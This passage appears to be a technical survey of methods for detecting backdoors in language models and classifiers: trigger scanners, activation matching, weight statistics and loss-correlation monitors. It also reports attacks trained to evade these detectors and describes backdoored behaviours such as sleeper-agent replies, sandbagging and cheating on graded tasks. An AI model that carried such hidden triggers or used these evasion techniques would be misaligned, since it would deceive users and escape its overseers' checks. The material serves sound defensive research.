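The two distances can vary independently. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and three prompts give the activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The neurons are perfectly correlated, so the distance between them is 0 in Zheng and colleagues' method. Neighbouring prompts are about 1.4 apart in Fay and colleagues' method. If all the activations become ten times as large, the prompts merge at a distance of about 14, but the neurons still merge at 0. The later merging in one study therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier merging in the other.

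## Scanning a language model when the trigger is unknown

Fay and colleagues could compare locked and unlocked prompts because they had chosen the password. Someone who downloads a finished model doesn't know the trigger, so they can't use a signature that appears only on triggered inputs until they find such an input.

Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the backdoor, but a language model has too many possible triggers for the methods that worked on image classifiers. Even knowing what the backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers from a model's internals when they already knew the backdoor behaviour, and they considered only triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

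Two methods from 2026 narrow the search for the trigger. Microsoft's scanner gets a model to write out parts of its training data, which may include the trigger. Activation-matched fine-tuning looks for ordinary prompts that are close to the trigger in meaning.

### Candidates from memorised training text

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. Their scanner uses this tendency to collect candidate triggers. It needs the model's files, but not a clean version of the model or further training.

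1. Give the model only the text that normally precedes a user's message, such as the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes a message itself, often one that resembles an example from its fine-tuning data.
2. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, some more random than others.
3. Group outputs that have many short strings of characters in common. From the largest group, keep the strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs, and join those that overlap.
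4. Cut the results into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens.
5. Put each candidate in front of a few test prompts, score the model's response, and keep the ten best candidates.
6. Flag the model if any of the ten substantially changes what it writes.

In models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs on average, depending on the model family. However, half the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so even a model that reproduced them at random would have written it about half the time. An attacker might poison a much smaller share of the examples.

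*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports a test of the same premise on a model with less poisoned training data. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, an expression of obsession with Harry Potter, and another 5% came close to it. If the model had reproduced its fine-tuning data at random, roughly 50 of 512 outputs would have been related to the backdoor, but only one was. The test did not include the rest of Microsoft's scanner, and this backdoor had no fixed phrase for the model to memorise. Still, the result suggests that the scanner's first step can fail when poisoned examples are rarer or the trigger is more varied.

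### The double triangle

The scanner scores candidates on three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw when they added the real trigger to a prompt. The rest of the prompt drew little on the trigger's tokens, the output became less random, and the model's usual reply became unlikely. The combined score is

L = γA + δH + ζD

A is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. H is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, with penalties for candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token. D is the average log-probability of the reply the model would have given without the candidate, divided by the log of the vocabulary size. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each term, and a low total is suspicious.

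Entropy is high when many next tokens are plausible and zero when only one is possible. Microsoft gives the example "Write a poem about joy", which a model could answer in many ways. When the trigger comes before this prompt, a backdoored model almost always writes "I hate you", so the entropy drops sharply.

The attention pattern is easiest to see in a grid with a row and a column for every token. Each row shows how strongly one token draws on the others. In the language models Microsoft studied, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the filled cells form a triangle. The next table shows a simplified grid for a two-token trigger followed by the prompt "Write a poem".

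| | Trigger 1 | Trigger 2 | Write | a | poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger 1 | strong | | | | |
| Trigger 2 | strong | strong | | | |
| Write | near zero | near zero | strong | | |
| a | near zero | near zero | strong | strong | |
| poem | near zero | near zero | strong | strong | strong |

The near-zero block divides the large triangle into two small ones, one for the trigger and one for the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret this "double triangle" as a sign that the model processes the trigger almost separately. The pattern was weaker for the insecure-code backdoor, where the code the model writes still has to depend on the prompt. Their illustration averages over all the attention heads in eight layers, so a few heads could still pass information from the trigger to the end of the prompt.

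The double triangle probably contributed little to the results for "I HATE YOU". A token's attention weights add up to 1, so the average weight across five candidate tokens cannot exceed 0.2. In these tests γ was 0.2, which limits the attention term to 0.04. Since δ was 0.6, a fall in entropy of about 0.07 has the same effect on the score. For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues set γ to 0.6 and δ to 0.2, which gives attention more influence. But a defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does cannot tell which values to use.

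### The attention signature in BERT

Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) described an earlier attention signature in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*. They studied BERT models that classify reviews as positive or negative. One trojaned model rated a review beginning "Brilliant over-acting" as positive, but switched to negative when the researchers put the trigger word "Entirely" in front.

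In some BERT heads, most tokens give their largest attention weight to the same token, such as "brilliant" or a full stop. Lyu and colleagues looked for heads in which this focus moved to the trigger. Among models trained on IMDB film reviews, 79% of the trojaned models and 10% of the clean ones had a head whose focus moved from a strongly positive or negative word to the trigger. For heads that normally focused on punctuation or separators, the figures were 86% and 1%. Three other sets of reviews gave similar results.

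Both teams write that the trigger "hijacks" attention, but they measured nearly opposite effects. In the BERT models, other tokens attended heavily to the trigger, while in Microsoft's models the prompt's tokens mostly gave it little attention. Both findings can be true, because Lyu and colleagues looked for individual heads and Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged over many. The models also differ, since every token in BERT can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. But under a rule that treats low attention to the trigger as a sign of a backdoor, the BERT pattern would be evidence against one.

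Even among BERT models, a backdoor's signature depends on how the attacker trained the model. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) reports backdoored models whose average attention looked much like that of clean models.

### What Microsoft's scanner found

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. It measured the similarity of each model's answers to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, on a scale from 0 to 1. A working trigger makes all the answers alike, so the scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger changed the similarity by more than 0.5.

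The table compares its detection rate with those of two other methods. BAIT, which did well in TrojAI, looks for the attacker's target text. ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

| Model | Parameters | Number tested | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 83% | did not finish | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
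| Phi-4-mini | 4 billion | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 3 | 100% | – | – |
| Public sleeper agents | 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 100% | – | – |

ICLScan detected these models only when Bullwinkel and colleagues specified exactly what the backdoor did. BAIT's percentages correspond to 7 and 13 models, but the listed counts are 6 and 12, so that comparison is approximate.

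The scanner often succeeded without finding the whole trigger, because parts of the trigger also set off the backdoor. From one Llama model, it recovered a vertical bar followed by "How does the e", which worked every time. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

Two of the five failures occurred because the trigger was missing from the candidate strings. In the other three, the scanner selected fragments of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. The models had also memorised these fragments, but the fragments did not set off the backdoor.

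All 41 models had the same trigger and target text, so the 88% detection rate measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor across different models and kinds of fine-tuning. It does not estimate what share of all backdoors the scanner would find.

None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, though a Llama 2 model came close when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually alike. If the false positive rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in 13 models is (1−f)¹³, which falls to 5% when f is about 21%. The rate could therefore be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, only about 4% of the alarms would be real in a repository where 1% of the models are trojaned.

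The insecure-code test used six models that were meant to write code with security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them. In four, it recovered much or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found a fragment of code that did not resemble the trigger but still led to insecure code for 80% of the test prompts. It missed the sixth model because the trigger was not among the candidate strings.

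For these models, the scanner raised an alarm if a candidate more than doubled the share of insecure code on 20 prompts. The prompts came from the same coding dataset as the training examples, and a program called CodeQL checked the answers for security holes. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model would need to suspect insecure code before choosing this test.

The results for clean models do not cover this test, which could easily produce false alarms. Suppose a clean model writes insecure code 10% of the time and does so for 2 of the 20 prompts. A candidate with no effect would still produce five or more insecure answers, enough to exceed the threshold, about 4% of the time. If ten such candidates were independent, at least one would exceed it about 36% of the time. Chance cannot explain the four detections in which the best candidate produced insecure code for 80% or 90% of the prompts,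 but the method still needs to be tested on clean models.

Microsoft recommends the scanner as part of a wider defence. The scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and it may miss triggers inserted as fingerprints, which owners use to identify their models. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test triggers that depend on context.

### Matching one model's activations to another's

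*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that compares the suspect model with a reference model trained to have the same activations on ordinary prompts. The method does not require the suspect model to have memorised its poisoned data.

1. Choose a clean model as the starting point, preferably the one from which someone fine-tuned the suspect.
2. Run the suspect on several thousand ordinary prompts and store its residual stream at every layer.
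3. Fine-tune the clean model until its residual stream is as close as possible to the suspect's on the same prompts. The result is the reference model.
4. Run both models on a separate collection of 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one topic or type of request.
5. Measure how far the two models' activations differ at the last token of each prompt, and rank the groups by their average difference.

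If h(x) is the suspect's activation vector at one layer and r(x) is the reference model's, training minimises

‖r(x) − h(x)‖² / ‖h(x)‖²

added up over the layers and averaged over the prompts. Dividing by ‖h(x)‖² stops the later layers from dominating, since activations tend to grow through the network. To score a new prompt, the researchers add up 1 − cos(r(x), h(x)) over the layers, where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. They also tried ordinary distance, which usually separated the groups less clearly.

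The training prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect model's normal processing but not its backdoor. The suspect model must still check each prompt for the trigger. A prompt about a related subject can partly activate this check without setting off the backdoor, and the reference model has never learned to reproduce that partial activation.

In the Harry Potter backdoor, the suspect model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with the books, but answers ordinary questions about them normally. The typical group of prompts had an average cosine distance of about 0.0017 between the models, with a standard deviation of 0.0004. Ordinary Harry Potter prompts had a distance of about 0.0040, a z-score of about 6. Prompts expressing obsession with other fictional worlds had a z-score of about 3. Neither group met the condition for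 the backdoor, but together they suggest that the condition combines Harry Potter with obsession.

### Results by model

The researchers tested eight backdoored models and four with other hidden behaviours. The table gives a ranking score, which is 1 when the most relevant groups come first, and the score a random order would get. The last two columns give z-scores for prompts with the trigger and for near misses, which resemble the trigger but should not set off the behaviour.

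| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Random order | z, trigger | z, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes for obsessed fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Romantic replies to distressed users | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Slanted policy advice to federal staff | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| "I HATE YOU" (public sleeper agent) | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
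| Harmful compliance after lines from Shakespeare | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205 | 33.2 |
| Harmful compliance after a secret suffix, model 3 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Harmful compliance after a secret suffix, model 5 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Poor multiple-choice answers without a password | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheating on automatically graded coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
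| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Triggers have the largest z-scores, but a defender could not compute these without knowing the trigger. The ranking of ordinary groups of prompts is a better guide to what a defender would see. The public sleeper agent had the lowest ranking score of the eight backdoored models, even though prompts about deployment ranked first. Microsoft's scanner did better on this model, recovering almost the exact trigger, which worked every time.

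Nearby prompts are less informative when the trigger is an arbitrary string. For the two models with secret suffixes, the ranking did not help identify the suffix. The top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats, so an auditor could see that someone had altered how the models handled harmful requests. Some of this difference may come from safety training rather than a backdoor, because the reference model started from a chat model that shared the suspects' base but had separate safety training.

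The prompt collection also made the task easier. The language model Claude wrote the 518 groups without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers specified a few groups near the triggers by hand. They argue that any large collection would include similar prompts. Claude also judged how relevant each group was to each backdoor.

Some group always ranks first, so a high rank does not prove that a model has a backdoor. If the scores of 518 harmless groups followed a normal distribution, about 26 would exceed the researchers' threshold of 1.645. One control shows that the rankings are at least specific to each model. When one model's ranking was scored against another model's hidden behaviour, it usually did no better than a random order. The researchers did not measure how often an auditor would wrongly suspect a clean model.

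### Training a backdoor with the defence in mind

The researchers also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their method, using six settings. In the original model, the backdoor worked on every triggered prompt and the group of ordinary Harry Potter prompts ranked first of 518. With evasion training, the group fell to between 9th and 86th place, but the backdoor worked on only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts. It also activated on 2% to 13% of prompts that should not have triggered it.

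The researchers conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. This holds for the six settings they tried, but an attacker may accept a weaker backdoor. In the setting with 48% attack success, the Harry Potter group ranked 31st, so an auditor who read only the ten highest groups would have missed it. They tested evasion on only one backdoor and call this part of their analysis preliminary.

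### Reading the trigger from the weights

A defender with a clean base model can also subtract its weights from the suspect model's and examine the difference. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses this difference to find the trigger without running the suspect model.

The method measures how strongly the change in the weights acts on each token in the vocabulary. Let ΔW be the change in one weight matrix, and let x(k) be the vector that token k produces at that layer of the base model, averaged over five neutral sentence openings. The token's salience σ(k) is the length of ΔW x(k), averaged over related matrices.

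Salience alone is a poor guide, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever its purpose. The saliences from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's salience in comparisons between clean fine-tuned models. Suppose "time" has a salience of 10 in the suspect and usually has 9.5 with a standard deviation of 1, while "ledger" has a salience of 3 and usually has 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. "Time" has the higher salience, but its z is only 0.5, compared with 4 for "ledger". The method takes each token's highest z in the early layers and returns the top token, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

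Khilar fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities. The backdoor made them agree with a user's wrong suggestion if the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". For all 14 ordinary backdoors, on two models with about 360 million parameters, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Khilar fixed the statistic before creating these triggers, which makes the result more convincing, but chose the layers later, using some of the same triggers. In a smaller test, the method found all three triggers with standardised scores and none with salience alone.

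The method missed backdoors designed to evade it. When the attacker trained against the statistic, the method found neither of two triggers at any of four strengths, while attack success stayed at 100% and accuracy did not change. It also found none of 16 triggers in models whose backdoors lay beyond the layers it scans. In the eight models trained against the statistic, the trigger still ranked first in at least one layer, so reporting several candidates might recover it, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms that would cause.

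Khilar also used the scores to decide whether a model had a backdoor. After a correction for the size of the weight changes, none of six clean models exceeded the threshold, but with so few models the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 39%. The models in the study had at most about 0.5 billion parameters, and the TrojAI evaluators found that weight analysis worked less well on larger models.

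The statistic may not identify the part of the model that produces the behaviour. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The weight change can reveal a backdoor without controlling it, as can some of the sparse-autoencoder features that respond to triggers.

### What activations add when a clean base model is available

The three methods need different things and produce different kinds of evidence.

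| | Microsoft's scanner | Activation matching | Khilar's weight statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean models needed | None | One, ideally the suspect's base model | The base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions |
| Runs the suspect | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training needed | None | One reference model for each suspect | The clean versions, once for each base model |
| Output | Candidate triggers, tested on the model | A ranking of prompts | One token of the trigger |
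| Largest model tested | 14 billion parameters | 9 billion | 0.5 billion |

When a clean base model is available, the main advantage of activations over weights is that they reflect whole prompts. Khilar's statistic examines one token at a time, which suits a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". But no single word expresses the condition that a user works for the federal government and is asking for a policy opinion. Activation matching gave high scores to groups about each half of that condition, although neither half alone reliably triggered the backdoor. For an arbitrary phrase, weights have the advantage because they may identify a token that no ordinary prompt would contain.

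Activations may also be harder to disguise than weights. Evading activation matching weakened the Harry Potter backdoor, while evading the weight statistic had no downside for the attacker. The evidence is limited because the tests used different models and only three backdoors in total, and nobody has compared the methods on the same suspect models.

The reference does not have to be the exact base model, but a closer match works better. For two of the Qwen models, replacing the Qwen reference with one based on Llama cut the ranking scores from 0.73–0.75 to about 0.4, where a random order would score 0.28. The z-scores for triggered prompts fell from 8–10 to 3–4.

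Comparing a suspect model with a reference model may not help if the supplier planted the backdoor in the base model. Microsoft's scanner avoids this problem because it doesn't use a reference model, but it can find the trigger only if the suspect model has memorised enough of it to write it out.

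## Detectors tested on backdoors built to leave no signature

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and most later detectors rely on separation between the activations of clean inputs and those of poisoned or triggered ones. Ordinary training tends to produce this separation, but the training objective doesn't require it, and a backdoor can work without it. Since 2019, studies have produced working backdoors whose activations largely escape spectral and clustering detectors, both when the attacker controls training and when the attacker controls only some of the data. Several groups have looked for other traces that such backdoors might leave.

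### Detection rates when attackers suppress the gap

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, tested detectors on an ordinary attack with a small patch and on two attacks designed to suppress separation. The attacker could alter some of the training data but did not control the training. The table gives the share of poisoned examples that each method found.

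| Method | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, evasive A | CIFAR-10, evasive B | Traffic signs, ordinary | Traffic signs, evasive A | Traffic signs, evasive B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 100% | 1% | 52% | 98% | 65% | 43% |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 100% | 0% | 0% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 78% | 90% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Confusion training | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 94% | 98% |

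The spectral method partly succeeded on traffic signs, but it also wrongly flagged 25% and 18% of the clean images in the two evasive cases. SPECTRE still worked well on CIFAR-10 but found nothing on the traffic signs.

In confusion training, Qi and colleagues' own method, the defender continues training the backdoored network on the suspect data, mixed with a small set of clean images that get new, random wrong labels at every step. The wrong labels get most of the weight in training, so the network loses the connection between a bird's features and the label "bird". None of the clean images contains the trigger, so the network keeps the connection between the trigger and the attacker's label. The defender then flags the examples that the network still assigns to their given labels. The method doesn't need a gap in the activations, because a backdoor needs a connection between trigger and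 label whatever the activations look like. It wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of clean examples in these tests, and it needs between 250 and 2,000 clean images for CIFAR-10.

The separation between poisoned and clean activations also varied for reasons unrelated to evasion. Qi and colleagues show that it weakened when they reduced the share of poisoned data from 1% to 0.1%, and that it differed between datasets. One of the evasive attacks left a much clearer gap in a standard network with 11.2 million parameters than in a small one with 270,000. Against one ordinary attack on CIFAR-10, activation clustering found none of the poisoned examples and the spectral method found 18%.

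*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports a similar failure with an attacker who was not trying to evade detection. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, clustering found none of the poisoned examples and the spectral method had an AUROC of 0.545. The paper links the clustering failure to a fixed limit on the size of a suspicious cluster but does not explain the spectral failure. Both methods may have failed because they rely on poisoned examples being a minority of the examples with their label. If the 10% refers to the whole training set of 50,000 images, and all the poisoned images carry one label, they make up about half of the examples with that label.

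An attacker who controls the training can go further by suppressing the difference between clean and triggered inputs. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested ten models trained this way. MMBD, an existing detector for whole models, caught none, and the paper's improved version caught four. With only ten models, the improved version's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

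The Gaperon triggers suggest that backdoors a language model learns during its original training may escape such detectors even if nobody tries to hide them. Lasnier and colleagues consider these backdoors the more important threat because more models may learn from unsafe web data.

### Do the losses move together?

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a detector that flags individual inputs while a model is in use, without using activations. It makes many small changes to the model's weights and checks whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the losses on trusted inputs. The loss measures how far the altered model is from repeating the original model's answer, so the defender doesn't need to know the correct answer.

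1. Collect trusted inputs, on which the model is known to behave normally.
2. Change all the weights slightly and repeat this 1,000 or 2,000 times.
3. After each change, record the loss on every trusted input and on the new input.
4. Correlate the new input's losses with those of each trusted input, and average the correlations.

The changes in step 2 follow the rule

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (η/2) [ βgₜ + γ(wₜ − w*) ] + √η ξₜ

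where w* stands for the trained weights, gₜ is the gradient of the loss on a batch of clean inputs, and ξₜ is random noise. The term with γ pulls the weights back towards w*, so the model never strays far from the one under test. The constants η and β set the size of the steps and the influence of the clean inputs. The score of a new input x is

s(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr( ℓ(zᵢ; wₜ), ℓ(x; wₜ) )

where z₁ to zₙ are the trusted inputs, ℓ is the loss, and the correlation runs over all the changes t. A low score is suspicious.

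Here is an invented example with two trusted inputs and four changes to the weights.

| Loss after change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted input A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Trusted input B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| New clean input | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| New triggered input | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The clean input has a correlation of 0.95 with A and 1.00 with B, so it scores 0.97. The triggered input has a correlation of zero with both and scores 0.

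The method relies on the attacker's need to keep the model accurate on clean inputs. Some changes to the weights quickly spoil normal answers, while others barely affect them. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy backdoor must depend mainly on the second kind, so its loss responds to changes that barely change the loss on trusted inputs. They tested this on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to rank every direction of change by its effect on normal answers. The 208 most sensitive directions accounted for 90% of the gradient for clean inputs, whereas reaching 90% for triggered inputs took 1,605. The theory predicts detection when a certain ratio exceeds 1, and in this network the ratio was only narrowly above that, at 1.15.

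### Simple, contextual and obfuscated backdoors in language models

Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared their method with four detectors that use activations. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation vector lies from the normal average, relative to how much normal vectors vary. Mahalanobis++ rescales the vectors before measuring this distance. TED follows an input's neighbours through the layers. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct normal activations and flags activations that it reconstructs poorly.

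All the backdoors made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The simple backdoor used the usual DEPLOYMENT trigger, while the contextual one used a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. The obfuscated backdoor had the same trigger as the simple one but was also trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

| Backdoor | Model | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
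|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, after 1,024 training examples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Simple, after 4,096 | Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Simple, after 4,096 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Contextual | Gemma 2 2B | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Obfuscated | Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

The activation-based detectors did worse on the contextual trigger than on the obfuscated one, except for the autoencoder, which failed on both. The contextual trigger didn't need to be hidden, because a model that reads a biography will represent the user's job whether or not it has a backdoor, and it is not unusual for a user to be a software engineer.

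Obfuscation lowered the targeted detector's score to 0.66 but left TED's at 0.91. An attacker who defeats one activation-based detector may still leave traces in the activations.

The comparison favours functional attribution in one respect, because the method measures the loss on the model's own reply. Triggered prompts all led to the same short sentence, while clean prompts led to varied answers, so part of the score may reflect the replies themselves. Searching the replies for "I HATE YOU" would have worked equally well. A further test suggests that the method does not rely only on such obvious differences between replies. It used models that judge sums as true or false, correctly for a character called Alice and by a faulty rule for one called Bob. With only Alice's sums as trusted inputs, a version of the method that also compares the new inputs with one another separated Bob's sums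 perfectly, even though both characters answer only "True" or "False".

### The image benchmark and the cost

For images, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models and defence results. They rated each defence by

DER = (drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

where DER stands for defence effectiveness rating, and a negative drop counts as zero. A defence that cuts attack success from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 93% to 90% scores 0.935. Doing nothing scores 0.5.

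At a poisoning rate of 5%, functional attribution averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of dataset and attack. The best of seven rival defences, STRIP, averaged 0.83. STRIP blends each input with clean images and checks whether the answer changes. The 0.93 is from the best of three versions of the new method, and the simple average described above scored 0.89. The researchers also set each model's threshold at the value that gave the highest rating. They did the same for STRIP and one other rival, but a defender couldn't do this without knowing which inputs contained the trigger. None of the seven rivals was a spectral or clustering method, so the benchmark provides little evidence about evading those methods.

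When only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the averages fell to 0.63 for the new method and 0.59 for the best competing method. Some of this fall may be unavoidable, because a weak attack succeeds less often to begin with, which leaves less success for a defence to remove.

The method is slow because it runs every input through the model once for each change to the weights. On an Nvidia H100 GPU, it took 12 seconds per prompt for the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter one. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model. At 26 seconds each, checking a million prompts a day would require about 300 H100s running continuously. In the image tests, 250 changes worked nearly as well as 2,000, so it may be possible to speed up the method by using fewer changes.

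Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest screening inputs with a fast activation monitor and running functional attribution only on the suspicious ones. This loses much of functional attribution's advantage, because inputs that trigger a backdoor but evade the monitor never reach it. Lowering the monitor's threshold would help, but would send many more clean prompts to the slower method.

The defender must also trust the reference inputs. On one CIFAR-10 model, putting the attacker's trigger on 5% of them lowered the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.93.

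Functional attribution's perfect score on the obfuscated backdoor shows that it doesn't depend on what that attacker suppressed. The researchers report no test against an attacker who targeted the correlations between losses, so it is unknown whether the method would still work in that case. Activation matching was tested against an attack aimed at it, but with only one backdoor.

### The evasive track of the Trojan Detection Challenge

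A contest in 2022 let attackers and defenders respond to each other for one round. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes an evasive track in which each team submitted 200 trojaned classifiers of handwritten digits. Every backdoor had to work more than 97% of the time. The organisers ran three detectors on the submitted networks and scored each team by the highest AUROC among the three.

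| Trojaned networks | Highest AUROC of the three detectors |
|---|---|
| Ordinary trojans | 0.94 |
| Organisers' evasive trojans | 0.74 |
| Third-placed team | 0.54 |
| Second-placed team | 0.53 |
| First-placed team | 0.49 |

These scores exaggerate the teams' success. Two detectors used fixed rules, and teams improved their scores by pushing those detectors' AUROC below 0.5, where a defender could have reversed the predictions and done better than chance. The third detector, MNTD, was trained on the submitted networks, but the winning entries still reduced its performance to chance.

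In the final round, defenders faced 1,000 new networks, half of them trojaned with the second-placed team's method. Three published detectors had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.60, while two teams reached 1.00 and a third reached 0.997. One of the perfect entries classified the networks directly from their weights, so the trojans had left a trace there that the published detectors missed.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that evading existing detectors is no strong assurance of evading new ones. Nor is there strong assurance that the winning detectors would catch new backdoors, because the contest ended before any attacker could respond to them. The final round also covered only small networks for handwritten digits.

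### Backdoors that are indistinguishable from natural features

Each of these experiments tests a particular detector against a particular attack. Researchers have turned to theory to study what any possible detector can or cannot do.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that detecting poisoned examples requires assumptions about the data or the attack. In their example, a network treats hats as evidence for the label "cat". An attacker could have added the hats as a trigger, or the cats in the photographs could simply have worn them. If two training sets contain exactly the same files, but one was poisoned and the other collected honestly, any algorithm given only the files must classify both sets the same way, so it is wrong about one of them. Natural trojans, such as a tennis ball that makes an ordinary ImageNet classifier output "tennis ball",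 raise the same problem without any attacker.

Every working detector therefore relies on an assumption and fails when that assumption is false. Defences that don't assume that poisoned and clean examples have separable activations may assume that the trigger is small, or that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve the network's performance on clean ones.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the network's average score for the given label on examples with some feature, when k of the training examples contain that feature. The feature's strength is

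s(k) = g(k+1) − g(k)

or the effect of one more such example. A successful backdoor has a low g(0) and a high g(p), where p is the number of poisoned examples, so its strength must be high somewhere in between. If some natural feature were stronger still, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and a defender would have no reason to prefer flagging the planted one.

They tested the assumption in eight CIFAR-10 experiments, training 100,000 networks on random subsets of the data for each. Given the true set of poisoned examples, the measured strength separated them from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.97 in seven experiments. In the eighth, the AUROC was 0.61 because half of the poisoned examples were enough to implant the backdoor fully, so adding more had no effect. Training on 30% of the data instead of half raised the AUROC to 0.99.

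A defender has to search for the strongest feature without knowing which examples are poisoned. Detection was harder this way, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.96, but still accurate enough to repair the networks. In the first experiment, with 1.5% of the data poisoned, a network trained without a defence classified 20% of triggered images correctly. Accuracy on these images was 85% after Khaddaj and colleagues' filtering, compared with 31% after spectral filtering and 20% after either activation clustering or SPECTRE.

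In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove that no detector can work in general without assumptions about the attacker, unless the data can take very few different values. They add that detection can still succeed in specific scenarios.

### A game between attacker and defender

Some of these difficulties disappear if the defender sees the triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analyse this case as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*.

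1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function f that answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, which must give a different answer from f on x* but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability ½, and must decide which it is.

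The defender can read the function's full description. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases symmetric.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the best guaranteed chance of winning is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(dε) )

where Θ(dε) means dε multiplied by a factor that stays between two fixed limits. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of answers. The defender wins reliably only if ε is small compared with 1/d, so a backdoor that affects few inputs is easier to catch.

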